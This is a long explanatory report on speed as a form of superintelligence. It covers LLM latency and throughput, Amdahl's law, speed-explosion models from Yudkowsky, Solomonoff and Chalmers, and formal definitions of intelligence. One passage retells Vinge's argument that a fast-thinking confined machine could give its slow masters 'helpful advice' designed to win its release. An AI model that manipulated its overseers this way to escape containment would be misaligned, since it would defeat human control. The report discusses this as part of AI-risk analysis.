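# Speed as a measure of superintelligence: serial thinking speed and inference throughput

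## Thinking speed, latency and throughput: the basic quantities

A superintelligence is a hypothetical intellect that far outperforms the best human minds. *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, requires this lead in almost every field, including scientific creativity, general wisdom and social skills. An intelligence explosion is a runaway process that might produce one. The statistician I. J. Good argued in 1965 that a machine better than any person at all intellectual work would also be better at designing machines, so each generation could build a more capable successor. The philosopher David Chalmers starts his analysis in *The Singularity* from this argument.

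Neither definition mentions speed, but a machine could surpass people either by thinking better or by thinking the same thoughts faster. The essayist Gwern, in *LLMs Can Be Faster Than You Think*, calls these super-smart and super-fast intelligence, and argues that no law of nature limits thought to human speed or requires a human-level AI to think at that speed. Bostrom later named the fast kind speed superintelligence and distinguished it from collective and quality superintelligence. Pablo, in the Effective Altruism Forum wiki entry *Speed superintelligence*, describes it as a system that matches the abilities of an ordinary human mind but works much faster.

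"Faster" can mean producing more per hour or finishing a given job sooner. Suppose a hundred people each write a page an hour. Together they can finish a hundred unrelated pages in an hour. But a ten-page proof in which each page builds on the one before would take them ten hours, because only one person can work on it at a time. Hiring nine hundred more people would raise the group's output tenfold without finishing the proof any sooner. A single writer who works ten times faster would finish it in an hour, even though she produces only a tenth as many pages per hour as the original group can.

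Serial speed is how fast one line of thought advances when each step must wait for the step before it. Throughput is a system's total output per second, summed over everything it does at once. Latency is the delay before a result arrives, so a system that takes ten hours to return a proof has a latency of ten hours. An outside observer measures all three in wall-clock time, which includes any time spent waiting, and none of them measures the quality of the result.

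### How a language model writes an answer

Large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT, process text in units called tokens. A token is a word or part of a word, and NVIDIA's *LLM Inference Benchmarking* gives an average of about 0.75 English words per token. The model consists of many layers of arithmetic, and running the input through all of them once is called a forward pass.

A language model produces an answer in two phases. In the first, called prefill, it processes the prompt. Every prompt token is available from the start, so the hardware can process them all in parallel, and the pass ends with the first token of the answer. In the second phase, decoding, the model runs the token it has just produced through all the layers to get the next one, then repeats the process with that token. *On Evaluating Performance of LLM Inference Serving Systems* (2025) describes this loop as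 ending when the model generates a special token that marks the end of the sequence. The key-value cache stores intermediate results for all the earlier tokens, so the model doesn't have to reprocess the whole text at every step. The steps still have to run in order, because each token is part of the input for the next. The model can't start on token 500, for example, until it has produced token 499.

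A language model processes the tokens of its prompt in parallel but ordinarily generates its answer one token at a time. A thousand-token answer therefore takes a thousand sequential forward passes, and running a second copy of the model on another machine does not produce that answer any sooner. *From Tokens to Layers* (2025) makes an exception for diffusion and similar methods, which do not generate text strictly one token at a time.

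To the extent that a model thinks in text, its decoding speed is its serial thinking speed. Reasoning models work through a problem by generating a long chain of intermediate steps as tokens. NVIDIA gives 1,000 to 10,000 output tokens as typical for such models, compared with about 100 for a summary.

### Timing one answer, and timing the whole machine

These measurements have no agreed vocabulary. Gaikwad (2026) complains in *Benchmarking Terminology for Large Language Model Serving* that published figures use "throughput", "latency" and even "tokens per second" inconsistently, and proposes definitions. The document is one independent researcher's draft at the Internet Engineering Task Force, not a standard, but its definitions are clear and mostly match NVIDIA's.

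Time to first token is the time between sending a request and receiving the first piece of the answer. It includes network delay, any wait in a queue, and prefill, so a long prompt or a busy server increases it. After that, the useful measure is the average gap between tokens. The inverse of that gap is tokens per second for one user, the nearest engineering equivalent of serial speed. In Gaikwad's example, a gap of 50 milliseconds gives 20 tokens per second, or about 900 English words a minute.

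The time to a finished answer, or end-to-end latency, follows from the other two:

time to finished answer = time to first token + (number of tokens − 1) × time per token

If a model takes half a second to produce its first token and 50 milliseconds for each later one, an 11-token answer takes one second, half of it spent waiting for the first token. A 1,001-token answer takes 50.5 seconds. A model can therefore feel quick in conversation and still be slow on a long problem, since a 10,000-token chain of reasoning would take more than eight minutes.

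The per-user rate has two definitions. NVIDIA divides the length of the answer by the full end-to-end latency, including the initial wait. This gives 19.8 tokens per second for the long answer above and 11 for the short one, although the model decodes both at the same pace. The difference between the definitions becomes negligible for long outputs. Benchmarking tools add further discrepancies. According to NVIDIA, LLMPerf includes the time it spends preparing requests and storing responses, which can make up 33% of the measured duration when it tests one request at a time.

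Tokens per second for the whole machine measures throughput, the combined output of all the requests it is serving at that moment. An operator raises throughput by batching, which means running many users' requests through the model's layers together. Much of the time in a decoding step is spent fetching the model's weights from memory, and the machine fetches them once per step whether the batch holds one request or fifty.

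Batching has a price for each user. *Pricing Time, Not Just Tokens* (2026) models the delay with a simple formula. If the prompt has x tokens, the answer y tokens and the batch B requests, then

latency = (ax² + bx + c) + y × (d + eB + fBx)

The first bracket is prefill, which in this model depends only on the length of the prompt. The second is the time for one decoding step. It has a fixed part, d, mostly spent fetching weights, and two parts that grow with batch size. Every user in the batch waits d + eB + fBx for each token, and the machine produces B tokens in that time.

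Made-up but convenient numbers show what follows. Let the fixed part be 20 milliseconds, and let each request in the batch add 0.2.

| Requests in the batch | Time per token | Tokens per second, one user | Tokens per second, whole machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20.2 ms | about 50 | about 50 |
| 100 | 40 ms | 25 | 2,500 |
| 1,000 | 220 ms | 4.5 | about 4,500 |

Going from one request to a hundred multiplies the machine's output by fifty and halves each user's speed. Going from a hundred to a thousand less than doubles the output and cuts each user's speed by a factor of more than five. The machine's total output never exceeds 5,000 tokens per second, however large the batch. Real hardware behaves similarly. *A Systematic Characterization of LLM Inference on GPUs* (2025) measured throughput against batch size and found that it rises at first with diminishing returns, while the average decoding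 latency keeps growing. A data centre can therefore have high total throughput while every line of thought in it runs slowly.

Many systems now act as agents, meaning models that work through a task by calling tools such as a search engine or a code interpreter. An agent may make dozens of model calls before it delivers a result. Gaikwad calls the total delay task completion latency, which includes the time spent on model calls, document retrieval and running tools. A local computation may take milliseconds and a call to an outside service may take seconds, and a faster model shortens neither. Gaikwad therefore rules out directly comparing figures for the bare model, the service around it and the complete agent.

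### The speed factor, and why quality belongs in it

For a task that both a person and a machine can do, the speed factor is the person's wall-clock time divided by the machine's wall-clock time for work of the same quality. If an analyst needs eight hours to write a report and a machine writes an equally good one in 48 minutes, the speed factor is 10.

The ratio of human time to model time is a speed factor only if the two products are of comparable quality. *GDPval* (2025), OpenAI's test of models on economically valuable work, provides an example. On the 220 tasks in its public "gold" subset, an expert takes 404 minutes on average. GPT-5, OpenAI's flagship model of 2025, produces a draft in about 4.5 minutes, some 90 times faster. But graders rated that draft better than the expert's work only 39% of the time, so this ratio of 90 isn't a speed factor.

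One way to make the comparison fairer is to hold quality fixed and count all the time needed to reach it. GDPval does this by imagining an expert who samples a draft from the model, reviews it, and does the job herself if the draft isn't good enough. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) calculates the result for GPT-5, using the 109 minutes that GDPval's graders needed as a stand-in for review time. If 39% of drafts pass and every failure means a full redo, the average job takes 4.5 minutes of drafting, 109 of review and 246 of redoing (61% of the 404 minutes the expert needs to do the job herself). The total is 360 minutes, a speedup of 1.12 times. If failed drafts took no time to fix, the job would take 113.5 minutes, a speedup of 3.56 times.

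That range is far below 90, and it is still too favorable to the machine in one respect, because the model assumes that the reviewer catches every fault. *Counting the Bandages* lists the quality of the finished work in this case as unmeasured, so the result may not be a speed factor in the strict sense, though it is closer to one than the ratio of drafting times is.

### Amdahl's law

In the GDPval case the drafting became some 90 times faster and the job as a whole only 3.56 times faster, even on the kindest assumption. Computer engineers have a rule for this. Let s be the share of the original time that nobody accelerates, and let k be the factor by which the rest speeds up. Then

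speed-up = 1 / (s + (1 − s)/k)

If the original time is 1, the unchanged part still takes s, and the other part shrinks from 1 − s to (1 − s)/k. The speed-up is the old total time divided by the new one.

An agent might need 100 minutes for a programming job, with 90 spent generating tokens and 10 waiting for a test suite. Here s is 10%. Chips that generate tokens 100 times faster would cut the 90 minutes to 54 seconds. The tests would still take 10 minutes, so the job would take 10.9 minutes, which is 9.2 times faster. Chips 1,000 times faster would make the job 9.9 times faster. The speedup can't exceed 10 for any value of k, because the tests still take a tenth of the original time. In general, the maximum speedup is 1/s.

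| Share not accelerated (s) | k = 10 | k = 100 | k = 1,000 | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9.2 | 50 | 91 | 100 |
| 10% | 5.3 | 9.2 | 9.9 | 10 |
| 25% | 3.1 | 3.9 | 4.0 | 4 |
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |

The same ceiling applies to GDPval's workflow. Review takes 109 minutes, or 27% of the 404 minutes the task originally took, so even an instant draft would make the expert at most 3.7 times faster unless reviewing itself speeds up. Using the machine adds this review step, whereas in the textbook case the limiting step is left over from the original job.

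The law is named after Gene Amdahl (1967), whose short paper contains no equations. He was arguing against enthusiasm for machines built from many processors. He observed that about 40% of the instructions in production runs went on managing data, and that this work seemed to be sequential. He thought a dedicated machine might halve that share but was unlikely to cut it to a third. This limited the gain to five to seven times, however many processors handled the rest. He concluded that effort spent on high parallel processing rates is wasted unless sequential rates improve by nearly as much. In this report's terms, raising throughput soon stops helping if serial speed stays the same.

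Twenty years later engineers at Sandia National Laboratories had a machine with 1,024 processors and results that looked like a refutation. Gustafson (1988), in *Reevaluating Amdahl's Law*, reports three physics applications with serial shares of 0.4 to 0.8 percent. Amdahl's formula with k = 1,024 gives speed-ups of roughly 110 to 200 for such shares. Sandia got between 1,016 and 1,021. Gustafson's explanation is that hardly anyone buys a bigger computer to run the same problem. People refine the grid or add time steps until the job again fills the time they have, and it is mainly the parallel part of the work that grows. He therefore holds the running time constant and asks how long one processor would have needed for the enlarged job. If s′ is the serial share on the parallel machine and N the number of processors, the answer is

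scaled speed-up = N + (1 − N) × s′

For N = 1,024 and s′ = 0.4%, that is about 1,020.

The two formulas are consistent. On a single processor, the enlarged job would take 1,020 times as long, but its serial part would take the same time as before and so make up only about 0.0004% of the total. With that share, Amdahl's formula also gives a speedup of 1,020. Amdahl asked how much sooner a given answer can arrive, while Gustafson asked how much larger a problem a machine can handle in the same time, which grows nearly in proportion to the number of processors. The Sandia physicists got finer simulations, but the steps that had to run in sequence took as long as before.

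## Speed among the proposed forms of superintelligence

Amdahl and Gustafson both took the speed of a single processor as given. But if the engineers who design the next generation of computers are themselves programs running on the current one, every hardware improvement speeds up the engineers, who then deliver the next improvement sooner. Chalmers calls the resulting runaway process a speed explosion.

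### Four years to infinity

The shortest version comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, later one of the best-known writers on the dangers of AI. Yudkowsky (1996) announced an essay called *Staring Into The Singularity* on a mailing list, and Chalmers quotes its central passage. Yudkowsky assumes that computing speed doubles every two subjective years, meaning years as the researchers experience them. Two years after AIs match human researchers, their speed doubles. They now get through two subjective years of work in one calendar year, so the next doubling takes a year, the one after it six months, then three months, and so on:

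2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4 years

The sum is finite because everything after the first term is a half-size copy of the whole series. If the total is S, then S = 2 + S/2, so S = 4. The first ten doublings make the machines 1,024 times faster and take all but about a day and a half of the four years, which leaves that day and a half for the infinitely many doublings that follow.

The researchers would notice no explosion, because each doubling would still take two years of their subjective time, and ten doublings would take twenty. Only an outside observer would see the doublings come faster and faster.

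The argument here depends mostly on the word "subjective". The essay's opening, as the blogger Laurel Papworth reproduces it in *Eliezer S. Yudkowsky and Singularity* (2005), states the rule three times: speed doubles every two years, then every two years of work, then every two subjective years. The first version describes the chip industry's record, while the last is a claim about what caused it. The record can't confirm that claim because human engineers have always thought at the same speed.

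Yudkowsky admitted as much when he returned to the idea in *Sustained Strong Recursion* (2008). To isolate the premise, he imagined giving Intel's engineers computers from ten years in the past or future, and asked how much the pace of chip design would change. He guessed that a doubling would take nineteen months with the older computers or seventeen with the newer ones, instead of eighteen. A commenter objected that nobody could simulate a modern chip on such old hardware. Yudkowsky replied that Intel would cluster the old machines at modest cost, though he allowed that simulating the physics of new chip technologies might be a problem.

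The engineers could instead run on the chips as emulations, which are simulations of human brains detailed enough to reproduce their behaviour. If they were then given chips six doublings ahead, growth as seen from outside would become 64 times faster. On this account, engineers who only used the faster chips would speed up growth very little.

Yudkowsky also wrote the argument as an equation. Let y be the subjective time that has passed for the researchers and t the time outside. If speed grows exponentially with subjective time, then in suitable units

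dy/dt = e^y, which gives y = −ln(C − t)

and y becomes infinite when t reaches the constant C. With a doubling every two subjective years and smooth improvement instead of sudden jumps, the limit arrives after 2/ln 2, or about 2.9 years. The figure of four years therefore depends on upgrading in steps, but the finite limit does not.

### Solomonoff's version counts researchers

Chalmers credits the speed explosion to Ray Solomonoff, a pioneer in the mathematics of machine learning. The model that Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, set out has the same runaway shape, but its variables are different. He writes c for the size of the computer science community, human and artificial together, with today's human community as 1. The amount of computing power a dollar buys is x, and R is the rate of spending on artificial researchers. Then

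dc/dt = R × x

d(ln x)/dt = A × c

In words, spending adds researchers faster as computing gets cheaper, and computing gets cheaper faster as researchers multiply. Solomonoff sets A at 0.1733, so that the human community alone would double x every four years. Combining the two equations gives

dc/dt = A(c² − 1)/2 + R

Growth at a rate proportional to c would be exponential, but growth at a rate proportional to c² reaches infinity in finite time for any positive R. Solomonoff's main example assumes that ten thousand human-equivalent machines cost $100 million and that the budget is $10 million a year, so R is 0.1 and the "infinity point" is about 11 years away. It would be 4.6 years away with ten times the spending and 21.5 years away with a tenth of it.

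He didn't believe the infinite result. He wrote that such results in science usually mean the equations have stopped being valid, and that this one depends on new technologies continuing to arrive. He still thought the research community was very likely to grow a hundredfold within the 11 years.

None of Solomonoff's quantities measures the speed of thought. His community grows by adding machines, each of which could think at an ordinary human pace, so the explosive growth is in total research capacity, the counterpart of throughput. He therefore has to assume that doubling the number of researchers doubles the rate of progress, and Amdahl's law gives reason to doubt that. Yudkowsky's version avoids this problem because one researcher who thinks twice as fast does in a year what used to take her two, provided her equipment keeps up.

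In a postscript, however, Solomonoff reconsidered and suggested that a machine with n times the capacity would be much more than n times as productive, because its parts could share ideas in full detail while human colleagues have to talk. He gave no evidence for this beyond the comparison with human teams.

### What breaks the sum

The proviso about equipment matters a great deal because without faster equipment, part of every design cycle runs at the old pace. In Yudkowsky's 2008 scenario, the emulated engineers have robots whose sensors and manipulators speed up along with their minds. If they instead had a first two-year cycle with eighteen months of thinking and six months of building and testing that nobody could speed up, each doubling of their thinking speed would halve the thinking time, but building and testing would still take six months.

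The result would also change if research became harder, even with perfect robots. If each doubling needs twice as much subjective work as the one before, the extra work exactly cancels the extra speed. The table compares the calendar years for these cases with those for the original.

| Doubling | Speed reached | Original assumption | Six months of each cycle fixed | Subjective work doubles each time |
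|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2× | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 4× | 1 | 1.25 | 2 |
| 3 | 8× | 0.5 | 0.88 | 2 |
| 10 | 1,024× | 0.004 | 0.50 | 2 |
| Total for ten | | 4.0 | 8.0 | 20 |

With the fixed six months, growth is exponential and settles at two doublings a year, which would still be extraordinary, but speed never becomes infinite. If the work doubles each time, the fast researchers only match the pace of their human predecessors. In general, if the subjective work grows by a factor g at each step, the calendar times add up to a finite total only when g is less than 2.

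A temporary halt in progress would delay fast-thinking researchers less than human ones. Yudkowsky imagines chip progress stalling for ten years until someone makes a hard-won breakthrough. Researchers who think 64 times faster than people would get through those ten years of thinking in 57 days. This holds only if the halt can be ended by thinking, rather than by, say, building a new factory at the usual pace.

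The hardware gains also have to make a single line of thought run faster. Chips that can run twice as many emulations at the same speed would double throughput without increasing serial speed. Yudkowsky addresses this by noting that brains do much of their work in parallel, so an emulation not yet spread over enough processors could run faster with more of them. He calls the scenario unrealistic, and Chalmers reports that Yudkowsky no longer endorses the argument from hardware trends in the 1996 essay. The essay's web page is now labeled "obsolete".

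Chalmers grants that physics sets a final limit, since relativity and quantum mechanics, or even a finite supply of energy, rule out literal infinities. But he doubts that human thought is anywhere near the physical maximum, so many doublings could occur before that limit is reached.

### Faster designers and better designers

Chalmers argues that the speed explosion and Good's intelligence explosion are logically independent. Engineers of fixed ability could keep making computers faster, and themselves faster, without ever having an idea that the original team couldn't have had. Conversely, each generation of machines could design a more intelligent successor but take as long to do it as the previous generation did.

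He then combines the two by supposing that each generation needs two subjective years to produce a successor that is twice as fast and 10% more intelligent. The calendar times are those of Yudkowsky's series, so within four years there are infinitely many generations, and both speed and intelligence pass every finite level. The doublings in speed make each gain in intelligence arrive sooner but don't make it larger. Ten generations of 10% gains multiply intelligence by about 2.6, which would take twenty years at constant speed but takes just under four with the doublings.

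Intelligence gains can also stall while speed keeps increasing. Chalmers considers diminishing returns, in which a 10% increase in intelligence leads to only a 5% increase in the next generation, then 2.5%. Continued indefinitely, these gains would level off about 21% above the starting point. Hardware could still get faster, and the result would be extremely fast minds that were only slightly more intelligent than their first designers.

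Chalmers doesn't count minds that are merely faster than human ones as superintelligent. He stipulates that an increase in speed with no other relevant change is not an increase in intelligence, and he reserves superintelligence for a system as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse. Speed still matters to his argument because fast hardware is one reason to expect the later steps to follow quickly. He also thinks emulation is not clearly a route beyond human intelligence, since copying a brain more accurately doesn't make it smarter. But he thinks emulated researchers on fast machines or in large clusters might find such a route much sooner than people would.

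### A dog at high speed

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, had drawn a similar distinction earlier. In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), he calls a human-like mind that merely thinks fast "weakly superhuman". "Strong superhumanity" would involve more than a higher clock speed, though he found it hard to say exactly what. He asks whether a dog's mind, run at very high speed, would gain any human insight from a thousand years of living as a dog. He implies that it would not, but adds that rewiring the dog's mind before speeding it up might give a different result.

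A "weak" superintelligence could still be dangerous. Vinge introduces the term while arguing against the engineer Eric Drexler's proposal to confine a superhuman machine. He asks the reader to imagine being locked in a house by masters who think a million times more slowly. A week for the masters would last about 19,000 years for the prisoner, so even a prisoner with an ordinary human mind would surely have time to devise some "helpful advice" that also led to his release.

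Vinge expected such a mind to wear out within a few weeks of outside time. The discussion of immortality at the end of *The Coming Technological Singularity* suggests why. There he argues that a mind whose capacity never grows would, after a few thousand years, be more like a repeating tape loop than a person. At a million times human speed, it would reach that age in a day or two. Nobody has observed such a mind, so this is speculation, but it is fair to ask of any argument based on subjective years whether the thousandth year of thought is worth as much as the first.

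In *The Singularity May Never Be Near*, Walsh (2016), an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, responds to people who expect a singularity because silicon is much faster than brain tissue and keeps getting faster. He argues that a dog that thought faster would still be unlikely to play chess. He quotes the psychologist Steven Pinker, who wrote in 2008 that "sheer processing power is not a pixie dust that magically solves all your problems". Walsh adds that human intelligence also depends on many years of experience and training, and that a higher clock speed may not replace them.

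He concedes that faster computers have let AI systems learn sooner and from more data, and he expects such computers to help build AI in the future. He even predicts superhuman AI within 30 or 40 years, but he argues against the idea of runaway growth.

The dog argument is a convincing objection to inferring high intelligence from fast chips, but neither Vinge nor Chalmers makes that inference. It is a weaker objection to the speed explosion, which starts with minds that can already design computers. The remark about experience is also weaker than it looks. A fast mind would accumulate years of reading and practice sooner than a person would, at least in subjects like mathematics, where it doesn't have to wait for events in the world. It would gain experience of patients, markets or crops at the usual pace.

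### Bostrom's forms and their reach

Chalmers left speed out of his definition of superintelligence, but Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) includes it as one of three forms, alongside collective and quality superintelligence. These forms overlap with the quantities that engineers measure. *Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group guide to the relevant chapter, compares the three forms to ways of being a better baker: baking a cake faster, baking more cakes, or baking better ones.

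Bostrom's standard example of speed superintelligence is an emulated brain running on fast hardware. He writes that at ten thousand times the speed of a living brain, it could read a book in a few seconds and write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon. Four hours at that speed would give it about four and a half years of thinking time, so the example assumes a thesis that doesn't depend on waiting for experiments. At a million times the speed, it could do a thousand years of intellectual work in one working day. The outside world would seem almost motionless to such a mind, which might prefer to live in a virtual environment or work through a very small body.

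Collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects working together. It suits problems that can be divided into parts, and adding members or organising them better improves it. Quality superintelligence can do intellectual work that people can't do in practice, just as people can do work that other animals can't. It need not be faster than a person at ordinary tasks.

The guide argues that greater speed is more useful than greater numbers wherever the two are comparable, because a group has to divide its task and spend effort on communication. For example, a person working at ten times normal speed finds a fact on the internet ten times sooner, while ten people searching separately find it only a little sooner than one. Groups bring together people with different knowledge and approaches, but the guide responds that one fast system could try varied approaches in turn.

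That answer overlooks the possibility that a mind can't abandon its own habits on demand, however much time it has. But speed may have another advantage. One commenter on the guide says that, by his own count, significant advances per scientist fell by three to four orders of magnitude between 1800 and 2000, and he blames a scientific community that can't absorb what it produces. A single fast mind would not have that problem with its own results. Another commenter, who works on graphene, says each experiment in his field had to be far more complicated than the last because the simple ones had been done. If this explains the decline, a fast mind would face the same problem as everyone else. Neither commenter offers evidence that would settle which explanation is right.

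Bostrom says the forms differ in "direct reach", the tasks each can do well through its own kind of advantage. He argues that their "indirect reach" is the same because each could eventually create the others. For example, a speed superintelligence might design a mind of higher quality to do what it couldn't do itself.

This step requires the fast mind to be capable of the design work at all. A fast dog would never begin to study computer science, however much time it had, so its indirect reach is no greater than its direct reach. A human-level mind could do the work, since human researchers already build and improve learning systems. Walsh gives evidence of this when he argues separately that being good at a task doesn't make a system good at improving itself. He points out that deep learning algorithms did not improve themselves and that people improved them through hard work. If people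 can do this slowly, emulations of the same people could do it fast, apart from whatever waiting the work involves.

Walsh notes that humans may or may not be intelligent enough to design a mind that surpasses them, which is a different task from improving today's algorithms. Chalmers finds it implausible that the human ability to create intelligence stops at about the human level, but if it did, more subjective time would not help. The claim about indirect reach also leaves unspecified how long this would take. "Eventually" could mean a week or several centuries of outside time, and that difference is most of what matters to the people outside.

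### Returns on speed

In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) treats the dispute as a question about returns on investment, asking how much additional cognitive work a machine gains by investing cognitive work in a larger, faster or better-designed brain. He discusses the returns on brain size, speed and population under separate headings.

*Sustained Strong Recursion* gives the reason for distinguishing speed from the number of minds and from their design. Ten thousand researchers can't do in one year what a hundred can do in a hundred years, although both groups put in ten thousand researcher-years, so time matters more than numbers in this case. The design of the mind can matter more than time, since a chimpanzee has about a quarter of a human's cranial capacity but can't do in four years what a human does in one. Yudkowsky therefore says that imagining merely faster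 researchers avoids the difficult and interesting part of the problem.

"Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics" (2013) illustrates how returns build up with the first nuclear reactor, built in Chicago in 1942. Each neutron led on average to k new ones, so the reaction would die out with k below 1 and grow with k above 1. In the Chicago pile k was 1.0006, and the neutron count doubled every two minutes. Growth was this slow because 0.6% of the neutrons came late, from the breakdown of fission products. Without that delay, the count would have doubled every tenth of a second at the same k. Yudkowsky doesn't offer this as evidence about minds, but it separates two things that discussions of speed often confuse. Whether there is growth depends on the return per cycle, while faster thinking shortens only the delay within each cycle, which determines how fast the growth is.

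Yudkowsky sketches two outcomes that depend on the returns to cognitive work. In an "intelligence fizzle", performance rises only with the logarithm of the work invested. A million times more thinking then adds a fixed amount to performance instead of multiplying it, and faster chips achieve so little that nobody builds the factories for them. In an "intelligence explosion", the returns are large. Yudkowsky defends this case partly by noting that farming, science and computers all brought gains even though nobody could use those gains to build faster neurons or larger brains. A machine could upgrade its own hardware in this way. It could also improve its software or take over more servers without waiting for a new chip factory, which the 1996 speed explosion scenario required at every step. However, more servers would mainly add throughput.

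These writers agree that running a mind faster does not by itself make it a better mind. Bostrom calls a fast human-level mind superintelligent, but that is a choice of terms, and he treats quality as a separate form of superintelligence. The writers disagree about how much a fast mind of human ability could achieve by improving its own design. The answer depends on how many hard problems can be solved by more of the same thinking.

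## Formal definitions of intelligence with and without a clock

Chalmers stipulated that speed alone adds nothing to intelligence, while Bostrom chose to count a fast human-level mind as superintelligent. Anyone who defines intelligence with a formula has to make the same choice, by including a measure of time or leaving it out.

The best-known formal definition of intelligence doesn't account for how fast an agent thinks. In *Universal Intelligence*, the AI theorists Legg and Hutter (2007) collected definitions from psychologists and AI researchers and condensed them into the statement that intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. They then translated each part of that statement into mathematics.

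### A score that counts turns

In their framework, an agent and its environment take turns. In each cycle, the environment sends an observation and a reward, and the agent responds with an action. In one of their examples, a player guesses how many of two tossed 50-cent coins will land heads and keeps both coins if the guess is right. If the coins are fair, the best policy is to guess one every time, which wins half the rounds. A player who notices that the coins are biased may do better with a different guess.

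An agent's score is its expected reward in every possible environment, with more weight on the simple ones:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Υ | The agent's universal intelligence, a number between 0 and 1 |
| π | The agent, treated as a function that takes the whole history of observations, rewards and actions and returns the next action |
| μ | One environment. The sum runs over every computable environment whose rewards never add up to more than 1 |
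| V(π, μ) | The total reward the agent can expect to collect in that environment |
| K(μ) | The environment's Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it |

The factor 2^(−K(μ)) halves an environment's weight for each additional bit, so a 10-bit environment counts 1,024 times as much as a 20-bit one. Legg and Hutter chose this weighting to favour agents that prefer simple explanations. IBM's chess computer Deep Blue scores very low because it can only play chess, which is one fairly complex environment among infinitely many. AIXI, a theoretical agent that Hutter devised, has the highest possible score. It considers every environment consistent with its experience, weights each by its simplicity, and picks the action with the highest expected future reward. No program can compute K in general, so no computer can run AIXI and nobody can calculate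 Υ exactly. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011) lists the measure's unsuitability for testing real agents as its major downside.

Nothing in the formula refers to seconds. V adds up the rewards from each cycle, and the next cycle begins whenever the agent has answered. The agent π is a function, which has no running time, so two programs that respond identically to every history are the same π and have the same Υ, even if one answers in a microsecond and the other in a century.

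Υ depends on how fast an agent learns, measured in cycles rather than seconds. Legg and Hutter describe one agent that soon learns to earn a reward of 0.9 per cycle and another that explores for 80 cycles, averaging 0.2, before earning 1.0 per cycle. After 100 cycles, the first has earned about 90 in total and the second 36. After 1,000 cycles, the second is ahead, with 936 to about 900. Legg and Hutter call an agent that learns from few cycles "data efficient", and a program on a very slow computer could be extremely data efficient.

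### The case for leaving time out

*Measuring Intelligence through Games* (2011) notes that Legg and Hutter deliberately left time and memory limits out of their definition of intelligence. Some definitions they collected mention such limits. The futurist Ray Kurzweil, for instance, defines intelligence as the optimal use of limited resources, including time, to achieve goals. Legg and Hutter reply that adding resource limits to the definition is "either superfluous, or wrong".

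Legg and Hutter argue that a limit on computation in the definition of intelligence would be superfluous if such limits are an unavoidable part of reality, because every real agent is already subject to them. It would be wrong if somebody discovered a vastly more powerful kind of computer, because it would be odd to deny that the resulting machines were intelligent merely because they used so much computation. Legg and Hutter add that people don't normally judge intelligence relative to resources. If a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a human, nobody would call it more intelligent than a human because its brain was smaller. Similarly, if a machine looks up every answer in an absurdly large table and succeeds across a wide range of environments, they don't care how inefficient it is.

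The rat example is a good argument against dividing intelligence by brain size, but it has little bearing on how to treat time. A rat that could match any human's reasoning but took a year over each step would be much harder to classify.

The claim that limits are superfluous is also incomplete. A limit on computing power affects an agent's performance only where slowness is penalized, and in Legg and Hutter's framework the environment waits for each action, however long the agent takes. A slow agent could lose to a fast one at every task with a deadline and still have the same Υ score. Legg and Hutter regard efficiency as a key goal of AI research, but separate from intelligence.

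### Speeding up the agent, the world or both

Hutter (2012) returned to the subject in *Can Intelligence Explode?*, which extends Chalmers's analysis. He imagines a virtual world of software minds, perhaps copies of human ones, whose computers keep getting faster, and asks who would notice the speedup.

Suppose the extra computing power speeds up the minds and their surroundings equally. Thoughts, conversations and virtual weather keep the same pace relative to each other, so nothing changes for the inhabitants. If they could see the physical world, they would see everything in it slow down, but the people there would appear no less intelligent.

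Speeding up only the environment has the same effect as slowing down the agent. The agent receives more information between actions, so it can make better-informed decisions if it has enough computing power to process it. Hutter compares this to working with very slow colleagues who suddenly start to answer quickly. He expects the benefit to run out eventually, because limited computing power restricts how much the agent can search through.

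Speeding up only the agent does the reverse. The agent can think longer about each observation, which should improve its decisions, but it learns less about the world per hour of its own time. A detective who thought a thousand times faster than normal could spend nearly three subjective years going over the same clues while waiting a day for laboratory results. Hutter suspects there is a limit here too, because a limited amount of information may support only so much reasoning, though he finds this case much less clear.

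Whether the faster agent has improved therefore depends on the clock. Its decisions get better per second of outside time, while per hour of its own time they are better reasoned but less well informed.

The operators of the virtual world could also spend the extra computing power on more inhabitants, which would raise throughput without changing serial speed. Hutter thinks a larger society could produce more inventions per year, but each member's intelligence would stay bounded. The society as a whole might become more intelligent, much as an ant colony seems cleverer than an ant. However, he sees no clear link between the number of individuals involved in a decision and how intelligent the outcome is.

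Hutter expects a faster agent to decide better, which is consistent with Υ ignoring time because longer thinking can change what the agent does. A chess program on a faster computer might look ten moves ahead in the time it used to need for six, and then play different moves. That makes it a different π, possibly with a higher Υ. If the program instead uses the extra speed to play the same moves sooner, Υ stays the same.

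Hutter observes that many AI algorithms are "anytime" algorithms, which give better results the longer they run. With unlimited computing power, some of them reach the optimum in simple, well-defined problems, but in realistic learning problems they usually level off below it. AIXI would make optimal decisions in any situation, but only with infinite computation. He concludes that it is "non-trivial to draw a clear boundary between speed and intelligence", which is a weaker claim than that no boundary exists. Υ assigns the same score to two agents that behave identically, even if one computes faster. The boundary is hard to draw when extra speed changes behaviour, as it usually would in a system that plans or searches.

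### If intelligence has a ceiling

Hutter also considers whether intelligence has a maximum. It clearly would in a world that consisted only of tic-tac-toe. Perfect strategies are easy to learn, so faster computers could not produce an intelligence explosion there. Chess also has a perfect strategy, searching every line of play to the end, but no computer in this universe could carry it out, so players can keep getting closer to perfection without reaching it.

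Such progress can look explosive on a badly chosen scale. Suppose perfect chess play has an intelligence score of 1 and successive programs score 0.9, 0.99 and 0.999. Converting each score I to 1/(1 − I) gives 10, 100 and 1,000, and the converted scores grow without bound as play approaches perfection. Hutter finds the original scale more plausible, because the last few thousandths are a small improvement in play. He allows that in a society of near-perfect agents, a tiny advantage might still decide who survives.

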